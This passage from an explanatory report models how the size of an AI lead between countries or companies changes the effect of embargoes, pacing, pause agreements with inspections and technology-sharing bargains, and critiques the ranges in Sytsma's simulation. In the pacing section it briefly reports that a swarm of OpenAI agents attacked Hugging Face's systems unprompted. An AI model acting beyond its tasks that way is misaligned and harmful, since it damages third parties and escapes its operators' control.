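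required δ = λ × 5 ÷ (years left until year 20)

With λ at 0.25, a cut of 0.06 is enough if the policy begins immediately. The follower needs a cut of about 0.08 if it waits until year 5, and 0.125 if it waits until year 10, when the leader is still less than four times richer. By year 15 it needs a cut of 0.25, which would stop the growth. Halving the time left doubles the cut required. This fits Sytsma's remark that the cost of delay is convex, meaning it rises faster and faster.

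All of this assumes that δ is smaller than λ. If δ is larger, the log gap shrinks from the moment the policy begins, whether the leader is twice as rich or 20 times as rich, and the policy can eventually reverse a lead of any size, though this may take a very long time. With λ = 0.04 and δ = 0.06, a twentyfold lead would take 35 years to fall to about four and a half times.

Even a policy that does not quite reverse the gap's growth may make the size of the starting lead unimportant over 20 years. In the flywheel case, strong denial leaves the log gap growing at 0.6 percent a year. At that rate, the leader would need more than 170 years to go from a fivefold lead to a hundredfold one, and about 70 years from a twentyfold lead, so it misses the 20-year deadline by decades in both cases. Under medium denial the gap grows at 5.5 percent a year, and the leader needs 19 years from a fivefold lead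 but only eight from a twentyfold one. This is probably why the curve for strong denial in Sytsma's experiment is nearly flat, while the curves for the weaker versions slope down.

### A follower with too little to spend

Outside the simulation, a wide lead could also weaken the policy itself by leaving the follower too poor to carry it out. In Sytsma's extreme example, the leader is 100 times richer and spends a tenth of its income on AI hardware each year. The follower would have to spend its entire income for ten years to match one year of the leader's spending.

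The burden builds up well before that point. If the leader still spends a tenth of its income on hardware, matching it would take a fifth of the follower's annual income when the leader is twice as rich, half when it is five times as rich, and all of it when it is ten times as rich. The burden also depends on what share of its income the leader invests. Sytsma puts current spending on cloud infrastructure at a few tenths of a percent of world output. If the leader spent only 0.3 percent of its income on hardware, a follower could match even a leader 100 times richer by spending 30 percent of its own, an enormous effort but conceivable for a country at war.

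If a policy's strength were proportional to the follower's income relative to the leader's, a policy that lowered the growth rate by 0.06 at parity would lower it by 0.012 when the leader's income was five times the follower's and by 0.003 when it was 20 times. With the same equation and λ = 0.25, the delay would be at most about a year for a policy that began when the leader had twice the follower's income, under three months at five times and about a week at 20 times. In the earlier table, where a policy's strength did not depend on the gap, the delays were 2.4 years, 1.3 years and half a year.

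This kind of decay applies to policies that require the follower to keep up with the leader's spending, such as subsidising its own AI companies, building its own chip factories, and outbidding the leader for scarce materials or other countries' cooperation. It applies much less to a refusal to sell. A country that stops exporting a metal loses the revenue from those exports, and this loss does not grow just because the buyer has become richer, although a richer buyer can offer more to any smuggler or third country willing to supply it. The cost of inspections and customs controls depends on the work involved, so a follower whose economy is growing may find them easier to afford even as it falls further behind.

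### A leader that no longer needs what others control

A refusal to sell can also lose force because the leader may learn to do without what it can't buy, as in the opening example of the metal embargo. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from the AI research organisation Forethought, considers how far this could go once AI can do all human work.

The essay assumes that growth then speeds up as an economy gets larger, because output can pay for more AI workers and robots, which produce more output. Under that assumption, a country with less than half of world output cannot safely cut itself off, because the rest of the world could trade together as a larger economy and outgrow it. A country with more than half could stop trading, accept the losses and still pull away. Forethought argues that this option would strengthen that country's position in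 any trade negotiation, since others could no longer threaten it with permanent decline.

The halfway mark compares the leader's output with everyone else's combined. A leader could be five times richer than its main rival and still produce well under half of world output. The rival's best chance may then be to persuade third countries to join an embargo. Forethought estimates that the United States produces about a quarter of world output alone, but more than half with its allies. A follower's ability to still organise effective pressure may therefore depend more on those allies than on the size of the American lead over China.

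The leader would still lose output by cutting itself off. No country can currently make advanced chips alone, and in Forethought's hypothetical example a sudden end to trade reduces output everywhere by a factor of three. This would leave the ratio between the leader and the follower unchanged, so the embargo would not narrow the gap. To do that, it has to hurt the leader more than the countries imposing it. The leader could also decouple gradually, replacing its foreign suppliers one at a time. Its economy would grow more slowly for a while but would not have to shrink.

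Such losses last longer when the leader's economy grows slowly. After a threefold fall in output, an economy growing by 3 percent a year needs 37 years to recover, while one that doubles every year needs 19 months. An embargo can therefore lose its effect quickly against a fast-growing leader that is only slightly ahead, yet hurt a slow-growing leader for decades even if the gap is wide.

Better AI may also increase a leader's dependence on others at first. Forethought expects abundant AI to be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI systems might direct German workers in German factories, and the new machines would then be in Germany. Selling AI abroad would also spread technology, which is the main reason Forethought doubts that one country would outgrow the rest without a determined effort to prevent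 that spread. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is firmer, describing lasting dependence on outside resources and other countries as a formidable obstacle to turning an AI lead into geopolitical dominance.

The disagreement is largely about how much a country needs before its AI and robots can build everything else. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* suggested that even a very strong embargo might fail, depending on the industrial base and raw materials needed to start an advanced robot economy. Nobody has measured that minimum. If it is small, an embargo would lose its effect soon after the leader gets AI that can run such an economy, but if it includes the whole supply chain for advanced chips, the embargo could still hold back a leader many times richer than the follower.

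Withholding an input from the leader becomes less effective as the lead widens only if the leader can use its extra wealth or better AI to replace that input. The leader can quickly buy metal from another country, but would need more time to replace the experience of a company such as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. A follower or alliance that controls an input like that may keep its leverage for much longer.

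### Lock-in

Containment might also lose force because the countries it is meant to influence have already chosen the leader's AI. Economists call this lock-in. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models how it happens when a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

In the model, customers arrive in random order, one at a time, and choose permanently between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose each customer's preference is worth 10 points, and every new adopter makes a technology half a point more valuable to later customers. By chance, one technology will get ahead. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, its popularity outweighs the preference for B, and even customers who naturally prefer B choose A. A's lead then grows with each new customer.

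A government subsidy that makes B one point more attractive from the start raises B's chance of taking the market from 50 to about 55 percent. Once A is 100 adopters ahead, the same subsidy has no effect. The government would then need to offer more than 40 points to win back B's natural supporters, and more than 60 to win over everyone. Here the size of the lead determines how strong a policy must be. A weak policy fails completely after lock-in, whereas in the one-equation example it always produced some delay.

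A large subsidy restores balance only temporarily. Suppose the government offers 50 points when A is 100 adopters ahead. Customers then go back to choosing according to their natural preferences, but only while A's lead stays between 80 and 120. Chance will eventually push it outside that range, and then everyone will choose A again or everyone will switch to B. Arthur concludes that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance has little room for error, because a small subsidy will not revive the weaker one and a large one will drive out the stronger. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the published version of the argument, Arthur (1989) adds that expectations can make lock-in worse, because customers who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it now.

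For AI, the relevant lead is in users, and the country with the most capable models does not necessarily hold it. A government that has trained its staff on one country's systems, built its public services around them and adopted the matching technical standards may be very hard to win back. A modest offer before the government chooses could therefore do more than a much larger one afterwards, which is close to Sytsma's claim about timing. But a company that can replace one model with another in an afternoon is hardly locked in, so containment aimed at its choices could work just as well later.

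Lock-in also depends on a technology continuing to become more valuable as more people adopt it. Arthur notes that if these benefits level off, the two technologies can share the market. An AI system might improve a great deal from its first million users but hardly at all from its hundredth million. The follower's system could then match the leader's quality with far fewer users, and its natural supporters would again have a reason to choose it. A subsidy that came too late to prevent the leader's rise could still help the follower get those first million users.

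## Can a wider lead give policy more room?

Most of the tools a follower can use against a leader become less effective as the lead grows. But a wider lead lets a leader that wants to slow down stop for longer before anyone passes it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this idea part of a plan for the whole AI industry. The essay calls for pacing, which means slowing the advance of the most capable AI systems so that safety work can keep up. Amodei argues for this because AI has started to speed up the building of better AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, if spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

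The plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. The lead matters most for the step democracies would take alone. In a passage quoted by Qian, a GovAI researcher, Amodei writes that this pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He argues that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, and supports limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and action against distillation.

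To use the national lead, American companies would have to slow down together, because their leads over one another are so small. Amodei says that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Anthropic has taken modest steps by itself. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

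### How much of the follower's speed comes from following?

A follower that learns from the leader slows down somewhat when there is less to learn. Amodei's limit leaves this out, because it assumes that China would keep its present speed while the United States slowed down.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. The smaller figure comes from comparisons of released models. The larger one starts from a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated that distillation halves that lead.

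The article suggests that following is probably worth somewhat more, because distillation is only one way to do it. A lab that waits a few months can also buy the same training data for much less. The article also suggests adding another two months to the American lead to allow for unreleased models.

On these estimates, the effect on America's lead depends on the kind of slowdown. If American companies kept building at full speed but released each model six months later, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the real gap might not shrink at all. If the companies gave up computing power instead, they would lose less ground than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, giving up half of America's computing power would shorten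 the lead by a little over three months.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) goes further and argues that America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, rather than its research lead of a few months. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. By the same estimate, it could match the Chinese laboratory's speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Pacing might not even cause much delay, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

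This argument depends on export controls continuing to work, and it would be weaker if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. A rival could also erase the lead overnight by stealing the leader's models, however many chips the leader has. Parrack thinks pacing would help reduce this risk too, by giving companies time to improve their security.

### How a six-month lag becomes twelve months

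*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, shows how long a leader can stop before the follower passes it. In the earlier example from this model, the leader kept advancing. Suppose now that it stops. If the follower's own research adds an amount a each month and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap, G, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

and reaches zero after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

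Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and both developers advance 1 point a month, so the follower lags by six months. The follower gains 0.2 points a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, which closes about 13 percent of the gap each month. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy each month.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap (points) | Follower's speed (points a month) |
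|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first six months and the rest in the next six. By the end it moves at a fifth of its original speed, because its own research is its only remaining source of progress.

The twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the judgment of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated that about 80 percent of the follower's progress must come from diffusion for both to be true. That share would have to be 94 percent if the lag were four months, and 58 percent if it were eight. With no diffusion, a follower six months behind would need six months to catch up in Gan's fuller model, in which research accelerates, or 4.4 months if it also had as much computing power as the leader.

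The estimates in ChinaTalk use a different method and suggest a similar catch-up time. If Chinese developers could learn nothing more from American ones, they would need about 13 months to reach today's American level with their own computing power. They would probably get there sooner, because they could still study the models already released.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for good, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, which in the example is only 0.2 points a month. But slowing down still shrinks the leader's safety margin. At half speed, the gap would settle at a little over 2 points, and the catch-up time would fall from twelve months to just under seven.

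### What the extra time is worth

Gan also estimates how much safer a pause would make the development of very advanced AI. The scenario runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. The risk estimates start from another judgment by the AI Futures Project, that unpaced development by a single leader carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The results are therefore useful for comparing policies but are not forecasts.

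When both countries race, the risk is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research capacity into safety, the risk falls to 29 percent. If it uses that capacity to serve customers instead, the risk falls only to 71 percent, so most of the benefit comes from how the leader uses the pause.

Slowing down as much as the lead allows is also a mistake in this model. A leader could cut capability research from 50 percent of its computing power to under 1 percent and still finish first, after 47 months. But even if it devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety, the risk would be 67 percent, nearly all of it from the follower, whose AI would by then be almost as capable and much less safe. With 5 percent for capability research and still a quarter for safety, the risk would be 41 percent.

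These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, perhaps because it can then defend against the other's AI. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, a 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The risk falls to 47 percent if the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A lead gives little protection against another country's accident unless the leader can prevent it or share what it has learned.

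The form of a slowdown matters too. One of Gan's policies makes researchers use AI models from a fixed number of months earlier, similar to Amodei's waiting period. This rule lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 68 percent when the leader is considered alone, but raises the overall risk from 80 to 87 percent when there is also a follower in the race. The rule slows the leader most near the end, so the follower draws close when AI is most dangerous. Gan did not test waits of 14 or 60 days, but the result is a reason to ask when a speed limit would begin to matter.

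A government can also lengthen the possible pause by making the leader harder to catch. In the same model, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Companies have begun to limit diffusion. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and early evidence from Anthropic suggests that this and related measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But developers who use the models for programming can still see the models' code and actions, and Chinese laboratories can train on those.

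### An agreement with a time limit

If both countries pause, neither falls behind by keeping its word, and the leader does not have to give up its lead. The danger is that one secretly resumes work. Gan studies this risk with a simple game in which the numbers measure how much each country values an outcome.

| | Other country pauses | Other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
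| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Whatever the other side does, each country gains by advancing, so without inspections both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Inspections can change this if they reveal cheating early enough for the other side to respond by restarting its own programme. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Inspectors need to catch only about a third of attempts in time to remove the incentive to cheat. With a 32 percent chance of being caught, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. A cheating follower has to be caught before it passes the paused leader, which gives inspectors twelve months at the start.

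That period gets shorter as the pause goes on, even if nobody cheats and neither side's AI improves. Both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating in the second year begins with the same AI as one that cheats on the first day, but has more computing power and catches up faster. The inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more.

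| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average time in which inspectors must be able to find a secret programme | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so once the last column falls below that, at month 18.9, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it cannot begin. With a one-month delay in restarting the other side's programme, the agreement can last only until month 14.8. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it, the agreement is worth more to each of them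 and can last until month 25.5.

Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's basic cost, such an agreement could never start, but it could at half that cost. If the two countries' AI is equally capable, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is harmless. It would last about a year if a country needed 12 months of secret progress to gain a decisive advantage, and would fail from the beginning if six months were enough.

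A wider lead seems to help by making cheating slower, but the follower also has to want the agreement. In the basic game, each country expects half of the control over advanced AI if both race, and the agreement preserves those shares. If the leader expects 60 percent, the follower gains less by complying, and the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9. A wider lead could easily change the shares in this way, which would make the follower more tempted to cheat.

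Month 18.9 depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, which are milder than the catastrophe risks in the scenario. With those risks, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. An agreement would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Even with the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, over three times what either country would accept.

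### When companies restrain themselves

Competing companies might slow down without any treaty or law, since a disaster would end their profits too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when they would. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (an all-out race). The highest safe level of capability rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than racing. Whenever the more capable firm is above that level, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

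If the risk above the safe level is a constant, λ, there are three possibilities:

- λ below (1 − g)(α − β): the firms race, and they cannot sustain a lasting joint slowdown.
- λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α: racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone.
- λ above (1 − g)α: pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not.

The lower threshold is the extra growth in profit that firms get when both race instead of both pacing. If the risk is smaller than this, both firms are better off racing. The upper threshold applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If the firm slows down, it gives up the profit from its own extra progress, (1 − g)α, so it will slow down if the risk is larger than that profit. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, because firms then gain less by outpacing it.

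Between the thresholds, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If both expect restraint, a leader at the safe level stays there while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety allows. A leader somewhat above the safe level may race a little further and then stop. If safety is very far behind, the leader races forever, because it would lose too much by waiting.

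A wider lead can make a company less willing to slow down. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is one half, the risk is 0.9 and firms discount the future at a rate of 3. A leader at the safe level values racing forever at 0.345 times its current rate of profit. If it is 0.1 units of capability ahead, which makes its profits about a third higher than its rival's, slowing down is worth 0.370, so it slows. The value of slowing falls as the lead grows, and drops below the value of racing when the leader earns more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival. The leader is rewarded for slowing only once its rival has caught up and also shows restraint, and a leader far ahead would have to give up high profits for a long time before then.

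This applies only between the two thresholds. Above the upper one, a leader at the safe level slows down however far ahead it is. The model also includes only profits. A company that cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down more readily, and a government might value its lead differently.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep each new model internal for a fixed time, L, before deploying it. A firm that starts racing then goes unnoticed for that long and builds a lead of L × (1 − g), which its rival cannot close even by racing in response. When risk is in the middle range, restraint can survive only if L is short enough. The evaluators in Amodei's plan could help by letting competitors learn about progress before a model is deployed.

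If American companies hold back each model for six months, Chinese developers have less to copy, but each American company also has six more months to race unseen by the others. Evaluators might avoid this problem by reporting how capable the internal models are without revealing how they work.

### A bargain for the follower

A leader could also persuade its rival to stay out of the race by sharing some of its technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft published by GovAI, models such a deal, in which the follower gives up research towards the most powerful AI. The deal resembles the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to develop them and get help with civilian nuclear power. Only nine of the about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so, though alliances and other causes also explain this.

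In the model, each new piece of research may bring a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both countries. Under the deal, the follower stops its research and the leader gives it one older discovery for every new one the leader makes, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, both race from then on. The follower gets technology without doing the research, the leader is sure of finishing first, and accidents are rarer because only one country is experimenting.

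Paying the follower to stop would not work as well as sharing technology with it. If the follower took the money and stopped, the gap would grow until the follower could no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this and would refuse. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the deal.

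Whether a deal requires a medium-sized gap depends on how profitable ordinary AI advances are. If they bring little profit, a follower far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If they are so valuable that the follower would keep researching however far behind it was, a leader far ahead may see no need to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a follower one discovery behind prefers to race and a leader three or more ahead refuses to share, so both accept the deal only when the gap is two discoveries. A leader may still share, however far ahead it is, if it is worried enough about accidents the follower might cause.

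AI today looks more like the profitable case, since companies earn a great deal from models well short of the most powerful ones imaginable. A country that wants such a bargain may therefore have to offer it before its lead grows too large. The bargain would also require it to share technology with the rival that Amodei wants to keep as far behind as possible.

### Would a leader use its room?

All the benefits of a long lead depend on the leader being willing to give some of it up. Qian doubts that the United States would. People in Washington told Qian that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would make America comfortable with pacing, but none had a clear answer when asked how far ahead was enough. Chinese models have stayed months behind on general tests of capability, yet many Americans still believe that China is catching up or even winning.

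Qian's explanation is that people also count Chinese strengths that would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Others point to well-known researchers who have returned to China, although 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. If such fears determine policy, "get ahead first" will be an argument against slowing down whatever the size of the gap. President Trump has already made a version of this argument. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and reports that he opposes slowing AI development because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead.

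Qian's evidence is largely about opinion in Washington, which can change after an accident. But the argument exposes an omission in Amodei's plan, because a lead can justify a pause only if someone decides in advance how large it must be. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that it is unclear what counts as a lead, in which capabilities and for how long, and asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. China might react while a rival was still enlarging its lead, even if the rival promised to use it to improve safety.

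A very successful company could also resist attempts to slow it down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the AI race when he proposed to pace it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh note that other critics fear government intervention would mainly protect the companies already on top. A company far ahead of its competitors can become too big to fail and can spend more on lobbying. It may also employ most of the people who understand the systems well enough to inspect them.

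On the other hand, a dominant company can no longer claim that a pause would let a competitor take the market. Which effect is stronger probably depends less on the size of the lead than on whether the government gained the power to inspect and stop the company before it became dominant.

### Which policies gain from a wider gap?

| Policy | Effect of a wider gap | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
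| A follower tries to hold back the leader | Usually weakens it | Whether the policy can stop the lead's growth, and whether the leader can replace what the follower withholds |
| A leading country slows its own companies | Strengthens it | How much the follower learns from the leader, and whether the companies slow down together |
| A leading company slows down voluntarily | Can weaken it | Whether the risk of disaster is in the middle range |
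| Two countries agree to pause | Gives more time to respond to cheating, but may give the follower less reason to comply | The cost of inspections, and what each country expects from a race |
| A leader shares technology in return for restraint | Often works best at a middling gap | How profitable ordinary AI advances are, and how much the leader fears the follower's accidents |
| A government imposes safety rules on a dominant company | Makes the rules easier to afford, but perhaps harder to enforce | Whether the government already has the power to inspect and stop the company |

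A policy that widens the gap can therefore make it easier for the leader to pause alone but harder to agree on a joint pause. Tighter export controls would let the United States pause for longer by itself. They could also leave China with less to gain from a joint pause, and the United States with less reason to offer China anything in return for restraint. A government that expects to slow down alone should want the longest lead it can get. If it hopes for an agreement, it may do better to negotiate while the gap is still small enough that both sides have reason to make a deal.

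## What can simulation studies establish, and what can they not?

The arguments for holding back a leader early and for striking a bargain before its lead grows too large both come from models. No two countries have yet competed with AI that can do every job a person can, so researchers have no past rivalries of this kind to study. Instead they simulate a competition on a computer, set up a game for people to play, or pay volunteers to race each other. How far to trust a result depends largely on how much of it the designers built in from the start.

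### Where Sytsma's numbers come from

Sytsma uses Monte Carlo simulation, which means running a model many times with randomly drawn inputs and counting the outcomes. There are 4,000 runs, or 500 for each combination of four head starts (3, 6, 12 or 24 months) and two speeds of investment, fast and slow. In each run, the computer drew the other uncertain inputs independently of one another, and every value within an input's range was equally likely. These are the ranges for the coefficients that determine whether a lead grows:

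| Coefficient | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology's self-feedback | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value (lower end); how much AI might speed up software research (upper end) |
| λz, deployment's self-feedback | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh, hardware's self-feedback | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
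| μ, income turned into hardware growth | 0.003 to 0.1 | Today's cloud spending (lower end); wartime levels of investment (upper end) |
| β, learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | No evidence |
| ρ, quality driving deployment | 0 to 1 | No evidence |

The results, averaged over the two speeds of investment, were as follows.

| Head start | Lead shrinks in the long run | Lead grows but stays below 100 times by year 20 | Lead reaches 100 times by year 20 |
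|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |
| All runs | 21% | 28% | 51% |

Leads grew in about four-fifths of the runs and reached the hundredfold mark in about half. A longer head start made extreme leads more common but hardly changed how often leads grew, as one would expect in a model where large and small leads follow the same rules. Under slow investment, 47 percent of runs reached the hundredfold mark, compared with 54 percent under fast investment.

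"Growing" includes some very mild cases. In the 28 percent of runs where the lead grew without reaching 100 times, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower at year 20. The follower would face a rival with a lasting advantage, but could probably still challenge it.

### How the ranges determine the shares

The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of it is above zero. A positive λx means an intelligence explosion, in which a lead always grows, so the choice of range alone produces an explosion in about 62.5 percent of the runs. The midpoint of the range, 0.10, is the value Sytsma uses to illustrate an intelligence explosion.

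Most of the remaining growth also follows directly from the ranges. When λx is negative, coefficients drawn at random from Sytsma's ranges pass the scarce-hardware test for a growing lead, βμ > λx·(λh + μ), about 47 percent of the time. Combined with the explosions, this gives about 80 percent, almost the same as the 79 percent in the simulations. The share of competitions that diverge can therefore be calculated from the ranges without running the simulations.

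Hundredfold leads depend even more heavily on λx. Of the 2,024 runs that reached one, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive λx. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, so roughly 78 percent of those reached a hundredfold lead, compared with about 5 percent of the others. A reader who put the chance of an explosion at 10 percent, and accepted everything else in the study, would expect a hundredfold lead in 13 percent of cases instead of 51 percent. A reader who put the chance at 90 percent would expect one in 70 percent of cases.

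Sytsma counts every run with a positive λx as an explosion, even if λx is barely above zero and the flywheel produces most of the lead. The 96 percent therefore does not measure how often the explosion caused the hundredfold lead.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a short calculation. Software progress in AI has recently doubled the effect of a given amount of computing power about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this four times faster for the leader, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying:

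0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.50. The fourfold speed-up is based on forecasts that range from threefold to sixfold. With a threefold speed-up, the upper limit would be 0.35 and 54 percent of runs would contain an explosion. With a sixfold speed-up, the upper limit would be almost 0.9 and about 74 percent of runs would contain one.

This calculation also gives the speed at which the log gap in technology would widen, about 0.5 a year, whereas in the model that speed is λx times the gap. The speed equals λx only when the log gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. If the log gap widened by a constant 0.5 each year, the leader's technology would be a hundred times as good in about nine years, even though the log gap never accelerated. Showing that λx is positive therefore requires evidence that the leader's advantage in speed increases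 as its lead grows, not just that its research is faster.

A range of 0 to 1 for β and ρ makes the flywheel strong, although the range looks neutral. The average of β times ρ is 0.25, whereas λx times λz, the force opposing the flywheel, averages only 0.034 when λx is negative. Without a hardware shortage, the flywheel would make the lead grow in about 86 percent of the runs that have no explosion. A range of 0 to 0.2 would look just as neutral but would lower the average of β times ρ to 0.01, less than a third of the opposing force.

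The simulation also assumes that the coefficients are independent. A follower that quickly copies the leader's technology probably also copies the leader's ways of using it, so λx and λz may tend to be strongly negative together. More runs would not show whether these assumptions are right. With 4,000 runs, the margin of error on the 51 percent is already only about 1.5 percentage points, far smaller than the effect of choosing a different range.

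### What the policy test leaves out

Strong denial's 93 percent success rate without an explosion is consistent with 77 successes in 83 runs. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 85 to 97 percent for strong denial and 57 to 77 percent for medium denial. The more serious limitation is that only about one in twenty runs without an explosion produced a hundredfold lead, because the other coefficients happened to be favourable enough. The success rate is therefore weak evidence about leads that grow more slowly.

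Sytsma also reran only the competitions that were known to end in a hundredfold lead. The reruns can therefore measure how often a follower's action prevents such a lead, but not how often the action would be unnecessary. A real follower that was five times poorer than the leader would not know whether the lead was going to grow or shrink. With average initial advantages and fast investment, a two-year head start alone would make the leader about seven times richer, even without any feedback. Many leads that later shrink probably pass the fivefold mark too, so a follower that always acted at that point would often act needlessly.

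Policies have no downsides in the model, so needless action does no harm. The leader also never responds, so the success rates for denial are probably too high. Leaving out other countries could bias those rates in either direction, because allies might help the follower enforce an embargo and neutral countries might help the leader evade it.

The assumption that coefficients stay fixed matters most over long periods. If λx stayed at 0.25, the middle of the explosive range, a 10 percent lead in technology would become more than a millionfold lead after 20 years. One can think that AI might speed up AI research for a few years without accepting that projection. If the feedback faded after five years, many of the simulated hundredfold leads would probably never occur, and a policy that only delayed the leader until then could achieve much more than Sytsma's results suggest.

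### Sytsma's checks

Sytsma tested some of the assumptions. Reducing capital's share of output from 30 to 10 percent changed the proportion of runs that diverged by less than one percentage point. Widening the range for annual depreciation, the rate at which buildings and machines wear out, from 7–12 percent to 1–25 percent made no material difference. Lowering the threshold for an extreme lead from 100 to 50 times the follower's income added about one percentage point to the share of extreme leads.

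The first two checks were almost bound to succeed, because neither capital's share nor depreciation appears in the conditions that determine whether a lead grows. Sytsma also varied important coefficients by 20 percent around each of the illustrative cases, such as the scaling wall and the flywheel. In each case, at least 80 of the 81 variations left the type of outcome unchanged, so the illustrations do not depend on exact values. But a 20 percent change is small for coefficients that nobody has measured, and none of the published checks narrows the main ranges for λx, β or ρ.

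In an appendix, Sytsma drops the assumption that AI can replace people perfectly. A decisive lead is still possible, though its speed and size may change. This check is more useful because it tests an assumption that many economists would reject for today's AI.

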